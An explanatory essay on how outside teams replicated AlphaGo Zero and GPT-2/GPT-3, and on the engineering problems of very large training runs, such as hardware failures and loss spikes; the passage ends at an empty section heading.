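Facebook's engineers had changed the code while their first network was training, so even they could not reproduce it. They trained a new one from scratch for their 2019 paper, and it reached superhuman strength in nine days. Their processors were slower than DeepMind's for this work, and a game took about an hour, while a new network was ready every 10 to 15 minutes. The team started with AlphaGo Zero's procedure, which discards unfinished games whenever a better network arrives. They then switched to the procedure in DeepMind's second paper, on AlphaZero, which lets those games continue with the new network. The switch made self-play more than five times faster. In a test with small networks, a player trained for 12 hours with AlphaZero's procedure beat one trained with the older procedure 100–0.

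One problem came from batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread. Standard software estimates both with running averages, which lagged behind the changing network and weakened its play. The team fixed this by recalculating the averages after every 1,000 training steps. DeepMind's papers mentioned batch normalization, but a reader who implemented it with standard software could still run into the problem.

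### What Minigo's engineers misread

Minigo's developers were Go enthusiasts with no connection to the AlphaGo project, though Google gave them computing resources. Their log of the runs, *Results*, shows how long they spent on faults in their own code. Their first run, on a 9-by-9 board in November 2017, improved quickly even though its batch normalization was entirely wrong. They wrongly took this as a sign that the program would work on the full board. In their second run, they found more errors in the batch normalization and a learning-rate schedule off by a factor of ten. In the third, a rewrite of the data-loading code left the network training on what was effectively noise.

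Some of the trouble came from interpreting the paper. Silver and colleagues wrote that the best network played 25,000 games in each iteration, so the engineers at first had each network play 12,500. They later noticed that 4.9 million games spread over 700 saved networks averaged only 7,000 each. They also varied the share of games the program had to play to the end without resigning, trying 5% and 20% before returning to the 10% in DeepMind's paper. The next version was clearly stronger, but they had also changed several other things.

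By late July 2018, the team was running self-play on about 600 TPUs and could complete a full-length run in two weeks. The new program beat every professional who tried it, but it could not beat the best version of Leela Zero from before that project started using ELF OpenGo's games. A second run, with 22 million games and settings as close to the paper's as possible, produced a stronger program that still fell short.

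The most important remaining difference was the value the search gave to moves it hadn't tried yet. Silver and colleagues wrote that this value, Q, starts at 0, an even game on their scale from −1 to 1. Suppose White is slightly behind and every sensible move has a Q of about −0.2. Any untried move looks better at 0, so the search will try nearly every legal move before it explores the sensible ones more deeply. For Black, who is ahead, untried moves look worse than sensible ones, and the search may hardly try any alternatives. Minigo's engineers thought this couldn't be right, so they gave each untried move the average value of the position it came from.

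Go programmers had argued about the starting value of Q since the paper came out, and a reply from one of its main authors didn't settle the argument. In September 2018, the Minigo team tried starting Q at 0 for three days, but stopped because the program improved more slowly and became unstable.

Several runs later, the engineers read on the forum of Leela Chess Zero, an adaptation of Leela Zero for chess (Chessprogramming wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*), that AlphaGo Zero had counted untried moves as losses. That would fit the published value of 0 for those moves if DeepMind's program scored a loss as 0 and a win as 1, although the paper uses a different scale. When the engineers made the change, Minigo became dramatically stronger and beat the Leela Zero network it had previously been unable to beat. It was also the first version of Minigo to consistently read ladders, which are long forced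 captures that can run across the board.

The engineers had not seriously considered this option. It makes the search follow one line deeply before trying the next, and they had thought this went against the spirit of tree search. Their experience helped them see that the literal reading was poor, but it also led them away from the right answer. Once somebody told them the answer, they could use it immediately because they already had a working program.

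### How KataGo saved most of the compute

Unlike the other three projects, KataGo, built by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, was meant to reduce the computation that AlphaZero's method needed. Wu calculated that ELF OpenGo had used about 74 processor-years to reach its final strength. KataGo passed that strength with about 1.4, roughly one-fiftieth as much. Wu then ran two-day experiments that each removed one technique and measured how much longer KataGo needed to reach the same strength.

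| Technique | What it does | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score prediction | Trains the network to predict who will control each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs | Supplies facts such as whether a ladder works, plus small rule-based shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Varying the search | Uses a full search on some turns and a quick one on others | 1.37 |
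| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30 |
| Forced tries and pruning | Makes the search try surprising moves, then removes the failures from the training targets | 1.25 |

Training the network to also predict the owner of each of the 361 points helps because an ordinary game gives it only one result to learn from. If the network misevaluates one corner and loses, the result doesn't show where the mistake was. With ownership predictions, training can correct the network's evaluation of that corner directly.

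Wu varied the length of the searches because the network's estimate of who is winning improves with more games, while its move probabilities improve with deeper searches. After the second day, KataGo ran searches of up to 1,000 steps on a quarter of its turns and 200 on the others, and it trained only on the turns with the longer searches. That averages at most 400 steps a turn, compared with 1,600 for ELF OpenGo.

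The speed-ups multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of roughly 5.5 unexplained. Wu thinks the short experiments underestimated several techniques, whose benefits were still growing when he stopped, and that software differences account for some of the rest. KataGo also started with a small network and replaced it with larger ones as it improved. By Wu's rough measure, the first network took about a twenty-fourth as much computation per evaluation as the last.

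KataGo's techniques saved compute even without carefully tuned settings. Wu mostly guessed how much weight to give each of the new predictions and could run few tests. He also published the code, so other teams could copy the techniques. Compute still mattered, though. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had taken more than 15,000 processor-days to train, compared with 513 for the network that passed ELF OpenGo, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

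### Was compute or information scarcer?

Compute was the larger obstacle for most of these projects. Leela Zero had a public repository within days of DeepMind's paper but took more than a year to reach the top level. Wu recalls in Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that he had ideas he could test only by doing part of a full self-play run, which the firm's help made possible. Facebook (2019) acknowledged that most researchers would be unable to reproduce its results even with its code, because they lacked the processors.

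Facebook had the processors and relevant experience, and it finished its first version within months. Tian had helped write an earlier Go program, Darkforest, and the team reused its game engine. Pascutto had written Leela, and Minigo grew out of an open-source replication of the original AlphaGo. These projects show what people who already knew computer Go could do with the paper. A team new to the field might have taken much longer.

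The causes of Minigo's delay are harder to separate. Until July 2018, the engineers named the rate of self-play as their limiting factor, but their runs also contained serious bugs. Slow runs lengthened the delay from each bug, since a mistake that shows up only after three weeks sets the project back at least three weeks. The later period gives a clearer estimate of the delay from the misreading. With hundreds of TPUs and most of the known bugs fixed, the team still took more than two months, and several more runs, to learn how to treat untried moves. Even then, it had other differences from DeepMind's program to test, so the misreading may not account for all of that time.

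Open code and data reduced both problems for later projects. Leela Zero used ELF OpenGo's games, and Minigo got its crucial correction from a project that Leela Zero had inspired. Wu took the idea of a growing network and a rule for untried moves from Leela Zero, and a small change to the search from SAI, another copy of AlphaGo Zero. He also adapted the prediction of the opponent's reply from Darkforest. He could measure his progress against the networks that Leela Zero and Facebook had released, and could even run ELF OpenGo's network in Leela Zero's software. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* uses AlphaZero as a case study of how people can fill the gaps in an incomplete publication by sharing experiments online.

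This sharing also means the four projects are not independent tests of DeepMind's paper. Leela Zero's early work and ELF OpenGo's first version are better evidence that the published method was sufficient, and both came from people who had written Go programs before. Nobody outside DeepMind could play against AlphaGo Zero. Tian and colleagues called their network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's smaller one. Its games against professionals show that it was extremely strong, but not that it was as strong as DeepMind's.

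### Why Go is easier to copy than most systems

Go's rules are exact, and a computer can apply them with very little computation, so every team could build the same training environment as DeepMind. The program also generates its own training data, so a team with enough processors needs no private dataset, licensed text or human labels. A team rebuilding a language model has to find comparable data first.

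Strength at Go is also about as easy to check as a TEA laser's beam, because engineers can play one program against another and see which wins. By playing their program against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, Minigo's engineers could tell that something was still wrong even when it was already beating professionals. Without those opponents, they might have thought they had finished.

Measuring progress during training was harder. Tian and colleagues found that ratings based on games between successive networks kept rising even when the program got worse, because each network only had to beat the one before it. When Minigo learned to read ladders, its engineers wondered whether it had really improved or was only exploiting a weakness in its older versions, and they settled the question with matches against outside programs.

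The standard network design also suited Go unusually well. Modern Descartes' essay *AlphaGo Zero* points out that a Go board resembles an image, so an image-recognition network works with almost no changes. Most games have a less geometric structure and would need a more carefully designed network. The method has spread furthest among games that share Go's advantages. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists Tencent's Go program PhoenixGo and Facebook's ELF alongside Polygames, whose developers have used the approach for Hex, Othello and Havannah, all board games with exact rules and a definite winner.

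## Rebuilding GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the open

OpenAI did not release the training text for its language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), so anyone who wanted to rebuild them had to collect their own. Outsiders still came close to GPT-2 within about six months. GPT-3 took them 33 months, and they used a different method.

### Two student copies of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the largest trained model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for fear of malicious use and released a much smaller one. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI switched to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released one about half the full size in August, but warned in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that misuse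 of that version could still change the plan. The full model followed in November. Other groups had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it wanted to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

Holding the model back could prevent misuse only if outsiders could not build their own. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to build one in April and May 2019 and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had never used a transformer or a TPU before. Google lent him a machine more powerful than the one he believed OpenAI had used, and he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money.

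With OpenAI's help, he then found that his copy was much worse than the original. The table gives perplexities (lower is better) from his *Addendum*, along with the scores OpenAI's paper reported for its smallest model.

| Test | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 29.41 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 35.13 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 65.85 |

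Leahy's model had more than ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's smallest but did worse on all three tests. He had been unsure of OpenAI's learning-rate schedule and of how it used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. He had also replaced the Adam optimizer with Adafactor to save memory, and trained the model on long documents more often than short ones. He thought he had found the faults and could fix them easily. But he had decided not to release the model, so he stopped there, and nobody knows whether he was right.

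Two master's students at Brown University did better that August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. The students had no experience of language modelling either, and Google again helped with the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its text, and their attempts to contact the GPT-2 team failed. For example, they dropped every document shorter than 128 tokens, which evidently did little harm, but later found documents as short as 40 tokens in a sample of OpenAI's data.

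Both projects had inexperienced people and enough processors. The clearest difference is that the Brown students started from the code of Grover, a similar model that another group had already trained, and barely changed its settings, so they didn't need to know why those settings worked. Grover's code also used Adafactor, so the change of optimizer is unlikely to explain Leahy's result by itself. Two attempts are too few to be sure, but they suggest that working code supplied details the paper left out.

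Too little training could also make a copy perform worse than the original. In *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, bkkaggle (2020) trained the smallest version for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI did and reached a perplexity of 21, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model.

### From $43,000 to about $40

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has rebuilt GPT-2 several times. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), he estimates that the largest version originally cost about $43,000 to train, based on 32 TPU devices running for a week at $8 per hour each. OpenAI's paper gave no cost, so he relied on a Reddit thread and a model's documentation page.

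Karpathy's llm.c, a training program of a few thousand lines, matched that version of GPT-2 in 2024 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, put the cost of the training run at $576. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives $672, apparently because it assumes a higher rental price for the same processors. Karpathy's next project, nanochat, measures performance with CORE, an average over 22 tests on which GPT-2 scored 0.2565.

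| Date | Project | Approximate cost | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | $43,000 | The original |
| 2024 | llm.c | $576–672 | HellaSwag |
| October 2024 | Jordan's speedrun recipe, scaled up | $233 | HellaSwag |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat, 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE |
| 14 March 2026 | nanochat, 1.65 hours | $40 | CORE |

The last training time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, and the cost is based on the same rate of $24 an hour for eight H100 processors. Most of the saving between January and 4 March came from switching to a newer dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours according to the project's own page, *nanochat*.

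Each of these models matches GPT-2 on a chosen measure but may trail it on others. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that Hugging Face selected for educational value, and Gundlach warns that this text may simply be closer to what HellaSwag tests.

Gundlach also tried to estimate what caused the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024. Processors delivered about ten times as much computation per dollar, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations. Together these would bring $50,000 down to roughly $1,700, so better software may account for the remaining factor of about 2.5. The inputs are rough enough that software could have contributed almost nothing. Gundlach thinks much of the reduction in operations came from knowing how to use data. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times, when it could have collected more text and used each page once.

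The contest that Jordan runs gives a closer view of how a recipe improves. Entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight H100 processors until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. They can change almost anything except the data. To rule out lucky runs, they must repeat the training often enough to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. Karpathy's llm.c set the first time, 45 minutes. (On older processors the same model had taken 90 minutes and cost $20, as Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, noted.)

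By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the time to 1.43 minutes over 77 successive records. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, sorted these records by the source of their main ideas. Ideas taken directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work contributed a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6. Most of the improvement was therefore available to anyone who read the literature and was willing to test it. But the inventions included Muon, an optimizer that the makers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted, although Hugging Face tried it for SmolLM3 and dropped it.

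Experience still matters in testing. Karpathy borrowed many techniques from the contest for nanochat, but some didn't work there. He also found that settings tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones. Some of what the contestants know exists only as code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) reports that many of the improvements behind that drop had appeared only in the contest's repository. Even the code could mislead a reader, because for months the compiled program silently ignored a setting for the span of text that attention covers, until an AI agent noticed.

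### What OpenAI published about GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) more fully than OpenAI had described GPT-2. The largest version had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. That comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so a student with donated chips could no longer attempt a replication. If GPT-2 trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, GPT-3 took about 350 times as much compute.

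"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, gave the number and width of the layers, the batch size, the optimizer's settings and the learning-rate schedule. It also gave the data mixture, in rounded figures: 60% filtered pages from the public web archive Common Crawl, 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's dataset, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI had filtered the web pages with a classifier that favoured pages resembling its higher-quality sources.

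OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, training code or training text. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" identified two book collections only as Books1 and Books2, without describing their contents. It stated that the model alternated between full attention and a sparser kind, but did not specify the exact pattern. An outsider could therefore copy most of the numerical settings, but not the dataset.

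### GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM

In July 2020, Leahy and others founded EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They first assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte dataset from 22 sources, and then trained models of increasing size as companies lent them processors. The largest was GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model had 20 billion parameters and was trained on 96 A100 processors. It trained on about 472 billion tokens, so it took less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

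Meta had enough processors to try GPT-3's full size. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s and described the run in *OPT*. Meta also published the engineers' logbook, more than 100 pages of daily notes. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. The loss also diverged repeatedly. The engineers would then return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and continue with a lower learning rate.

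OPT's engineers had to work out which checkpoint to restart from when training went wrong. The model's parameters were stored in a 16-bit format that cannot hold very small numbers, so the software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor and lowered that factor whenever a calculation overflowed. The engineers noticed that when training failed, the factor dropped sharply towards zero and the activations in the last layer grew sharply. They restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink. They also tried a simpler optimizer in the middle of the run, but switched back when progress stalled. None of this was in the GPT-3 paper, and much of it is the kind of judgement that researchers normally pass on in conversation. The engineers wrote a lot of it down in their logbook, although a reader still has to decide whether a new problem resembles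 an old one.

BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that Hugging Face coordinated, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model had 176 billion parameters and was trained on 384 A100 GPUs at a French public supercomputing centre. An earlier 104-billion-parameter trial had diverged irrecoverably, and the team suspected the 16-bit format, the same one OPT used, whose largest value is 65,504. For BLOOM, it chose another 16-bit format that is less precise but can represent values up to about 10³⁸. The older processors used for GPT-3 had no hardware support for that format, so in this respect BLOOM's engineers had an easier job than OpenAI's.

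Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested all these models under the same conditions in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022). The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, covering 57 subjects.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 78 | 42 |
| OPT-175B | 79 | 32 |
| BLOOM | 74 | 30 |
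| GPT-NeoX-20B | 72 | 28 |

How well OPT reproduced GPT-3's performance depends on the test. OPT matched GPT-3 at choosing sensible endings but scored ten points lower on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing would score 25%. The format may explain part of that gap, since HELM had the models answer with a letter, which is harder for weaker models. Zhang and colleagues had reported that OPT roughly matched GPT-3's average over 14 tests without worked examples.

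### Yang's explanation

Jingfeng Yang, a researcher at Amazon, examined these efforts in a February 2023 essay, *Why Did All of the Public Reproduction of GPT-3 Fail?* He counted a reproduction as a failure if it had about as many parameters as GPT-3 but didn't reach the scores in OpenAI's paper, so his main cases were OPT and BLOOM. He suspected the data first, particularly how well each team had filtered out poor pages, removed duplicates and kept a variety of sources. He also suspected the instability of the training runs and the changes engineers made to rescue them. Yang relied on published accounts and his own experience, and did not run experiments to separate the causes.

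The OPT paper suggests how the two causes could be connected. Meta's team left out several parts of the Pile because they seemed to make training less stable in small trials. The parts missing from its final list include scientific papers, medical abstracts, computer code and a technical question-and-answer site. Losing that text could well have lowered the model's score on exam questions without affecting HellaSwag. If so, the team gave up useful data to keep training stable, and more experience with stabilizing runs might have let it keep that data. Nobody has tested this by training a second OPT with the missing text.

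BLOOM is a poorer test of whether GPT-3 can be rebuilt from its paper. Its makers wanted a model for 46 languages, and only about 30% of its training text was English, which partly explains its low scores on English benchmarks.

### A smaller model that read more

All three teams took it for granted that a model like GPT-3 should be very large for the amount of text it read. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that this wasted compute. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens:

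L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The first term is the loss that remains no matter how large the model or dataset is. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. DeepMind concluded that the best way to use additional compute is to increase model size and data in equal proportion, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times the size and had used about the same compute.

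In February 2023, Meta applied the lesson and went beyond it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues introduced four models in *LLaMA*, all trained on public data. The version with 13 billion parameters read a trillion tokens, or 77 per parameter, because they wanted a model that would also be cheap to use after training. DeepMind's formula gives

GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 ≈ 2.00

LLaMA-13B: 1.69 + 0.15 + 0.18 ≈ 2.02.

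The smaller model should therefore have come very close to GPT-3 with a quarter of the compute. In fact, it scored higher than GPT-3 on most of the tests Meta reported, including MMLU (46.9% against 43.9%), though the GPT-3 figures came from earlier publications and the test conditions may have differed.

The formula itself did not replicate exactly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had to read DeepMind's results off a graph because the company hadn't published the data, and they could not reproduce its coefficients from those results. Their corrected version gives 2.01 for GPT-3 and 2.05 for LLaMA-13B, a wider but still small gap.

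If the extra text only brought LLaMA-13B about level, something else must have put it ahead. Meta filtered its web pages for quality, partly with a classifier that recognized pages resembling those Wikipedia cites, and added scientific papers and code. It also used a newer version of the transformer, with SwiGLU and RMSNorm, the two changes that had held up in Narang and colleagues' tests. Meta didn't measure how much each of these helped.

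Longer training also can't explain why OPT trailed GPT-3 on exam questions, because GPT-3 was trained on just as little text for its size. The gap must come from the data, the unstable training run or some detail nobody has identified. LLaMA outperformed GPT-3 without anyone having to find out which of these caused OPT's gap.

### Where the months went

| Open model | Release | Months after the original | Compared with the original |
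|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 | August 2019 | 6 | Similar perplexity on most datasets |
| GPT-J, EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model | June 2021 | 12 | Much smaller and weaker than GPT-3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 | Behind |
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 | Level on some tests, behind on others |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 25 | Behind in English |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 33 | Ahead on most tests |

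"Open" is generous for two of these. Meta gave the full OPT and LLaMA only to researchers who applied, although LLaMA's weights soon leaked.

To rebuild GPT-2, the Brown students needed donated processors, a scraped dataset and somebody else's code, and they had all three within six months. Leahy had the processors even sooner. His result shows that a novice could still go badly wrong, but the know-how he lacked seems to have been easy to get from others.

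Compute seems to have been the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 until early 2022. EleutherAI published a dataset within seven months of the paper, then waited more than a year for enough processors to train even a 20-billion-parameter model. Compute doesn't explain Meta's delay, since Meta could have afforded a copy earlier. Some of that delay was probably due to other priorities, but outsiders can't tell how much was due to those and how much to the time its engineers needed to learn.

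A shortage of compute explains little of the last ten months, from OPT to LLaMA-13B. Meta reported that LLaMA-13B took about 135,000 processor-hours to train, against 809,000 for OPT. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it needed only about a third more compute than EleutherAI had already used for GPT-NeoX-20B. With the right recipe, EleutherAI's volunteers might have come close to GPT-3 a year earlier than anyone did. They did not know enough about data and training length, and OpenAI could not have told them in 2020 because its own researchers had not yet worked it out. DeepMind found part of the answer by training hundreds of models, so a shortage of compute had still slowed the search for the recipe. After DeepMind published the result, Meta, a well-equipped rival, needed less than a year to use it.

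No outside team has recovered OpenAI's original recipe. OpenAI has still not published the contents of Books1 and Books2, and few people have had a practical reason to want them since February 2023.

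## What very large training runs require and how much has been written down

Two years after OPT, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 16 times as many processors. In a run of that size, hardware fails every few hours, and engineers also have to find faults that would never appear in a smaller run. Companies and open projects have published a lot about how they handle these problems, though the fullest records come from much smaller runs.

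### When one processor stops all the others

In a large run, each processor handles part of the model, part of the text, or both. At every step, the processors combine their results into one update, so none can move on until the slowest has finished. If one fails, they usually all stop, and the run restarts from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 47 planned and 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of pretraining. Faulty processors caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, processor memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (The paper gives the share for faulty processors as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.) The individual parts were still very reliable, with one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 processor-hours, or nearly six years of work for a single processor.

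The table also includes figures from *LLM360 K2* (2025), *TrainMover* (2024) and a later Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

| Processors | Run | Time between interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | LLM360 K2, an open model | About a week |
| 1,024 | A Meta job | 7.9 hours |
| 16,384 | Llama 3 | 3.1 hours |
| About 32,000 | A later Meta job | About 2.6 hours, assuming eight processors per server |
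| About 100,000 | Meta's estimate | 18 minutes |

The intervals between interruptions don't shrink in simple proportion to size, partly because engineers learn to prevent failures. Faulty processors were once the most common cause of interruptions at Meta. They fell to fourth after the company addressed particular kinds of failure and started removing malfunctioning processors more aggressively.

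With about 100,000 processors, a full restart took Meta up to ten minutes. Reconnecting the processors accounted for about 200 seconds of that, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 processors. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The run also has to save its state often, in what are called checkpoints. If failures come at random, once every 18 minutes on average, a run that saves hourly will reach its next checkpoint only about 4% of the time (e^(−60/18) ≈ 0.04).

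Meta divided the processors into groups of several thousand, each with its own full copy of the model. When a processor fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with slightly less text per step. The returning group copies the current parameters from a running group and contributes zeros to the update until it catches up. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the model, but they tested this on 256 processors and extrapolated.

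Failures were far more frequent in Llama 3's training run than in OPT's, but software handled nearly all of them, and people had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta had built much of its engineers' skill into its tools, which is one of the ways Collins thought a difficult procedure becomes routine. A rival can read how the tools work, but it still has to build its own and find a cluster large enough to test them on.

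### Faults that let the run continue

A slow processor can be harder to find than one that stops, because thousands of others wait for it, so they all look slow. Llama 3's engineers wrote tools to identify the processors most likely to be causing the delay. They also noticed that training slowed by 1–2% in the middle of the day because heat made the processors run slower. When all the processors paused at once, for example to save a checkpoint, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts.

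Hardware can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error. In Meta's job on 32,000 processors, numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers identified the server that held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They later wrote a test that repeats a short training run on a server and checks that the results are identical.

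Software that works well on a few machines can slow down on more. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the engineers training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, lost 22% of their training speed when they went from 16 machines to 60. They recovered it by repeatedly adjusting how they divided the model. Correcting a mismatch between two number formats made training another 13.7% faster. Readers of a paper that gives only the number of processors would have to find both problems themselves.

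### OpenAI's two years on GPT-4.5

OpenAI's engineers began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release and spent a year preparing for the main run. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on their April 2025 conversation, quotes them as saying the project took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort.

The team started the run with known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed it too long. Failures were most common at the beginning, when the hardware was new and nobody yet knew how it tended to break. At one point, the projected finish was about two years away, but fixing a few problems during the run made it much earlier.

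Several faults with different symptoms went unresolved for some time. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source software they used to write the training code (Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* identifies the function as torch.sum). Most users never execute the part of the code that contained the bug, but OpenAI's training run did. An engineer found the bug by reading through the code, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

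As with Minigo's untried moves, the engineers' experience had led them away from the answer. It helped that the team had the time and discipline to keep investigating an error it could have dismissed. A rival could do the same without hiring anyone from OpenAI, but it would have to pay for the staff time.

OpenAI had the money and skill to solve the problems of a very large training run for GPT-4.5, but the model was too expensive to use widely. The engineers said that people liked it much more than they had expected. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and wasn't sure it would keep offering it to developers. OpenAI's paper at first called it "not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line within hours.

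### How error spikes got published remedies

A loss spike is a sudden jump in loss during training. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a Chinese model with 300 billion parameters, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test scores almost to chance.

Google saw roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model it described in 2022, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. When they later trained the model on the skipped batches, it didn't spike. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the spikes came from a combination of the text and the state of the run. Google's method could therefore rescue a run without anyone knowing the cause. OPT's engineers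 used a similar rule of thumb, restarting with a lower learning rate.

Later remedies deal with two places where numbers inside the model can grow too large. The first is the output. Before a language model gives each possible token a probability, it gives it a raw score, called a logit. PaLM's engineers added a penalty called z-loss to keep these scores from drifting:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ(log Z)², where Z is the sum of e^logit over all tokens.

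The second is attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The model represents the information sought for a token as a query and the information available from an earlier token as a key, and multiplies the two to get a score. If the scores become very large, nearly all the attention goes to one token, and researchers have proposed this as another cause of spikes. A technique called QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling queries and keys before the model multiplies them.

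Marin, a project that develops language models in public, saw many more loss spikes when training its 32-billion-parameter model than with its earlier 8-billion-parameter one. The team asked other researchers for advice. Some said the run was doomed, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team cut the maximum gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, then limited unusually large updates. At a researcher's suggestion, it also began skipping the worst steps, as the team behind the open model OLMo did. These changes may have made the spikes milder but didn't remove them.

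By step 80,000, the loss spikes had become unavoidable. The team rebuilt the optimizer state from an earlier checkpoint, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried the Muon optimizer, but the loss eventually began to climb. Finally, it added QK-Norm and continued training from the existing parameters. The loss jumped once but recovered within about 10 billion tokens (some 300 steps), and the spikes disappeared.

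Marin's team knew about QK-Norm from the start but left it out because its 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial run had both been stable without it. The team later blamed "some hubris" for that decision. Meta also reported few loss spikes for Llama 3 and never had to intervene to stop the loss diverging, apparently without QK-Norm. Marin's team could learn about the remedy from published work, but not whether this run would need it.

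The Muon optimizer tends to make attention scores grow, so the developers of Kimi K2 invented QK-Clip, which scales down the queries and keys in any part of the model where the largest score passes a threshold, which they set at 100. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores of about 4,800 in a finished Qwen model. That model did not need clipping during further training because its scores had stopped growing. Someone who copied the threshold of 100 without knowing why Kimi's developers chose it could interfere with a healthy model.

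### Why the output scores matter

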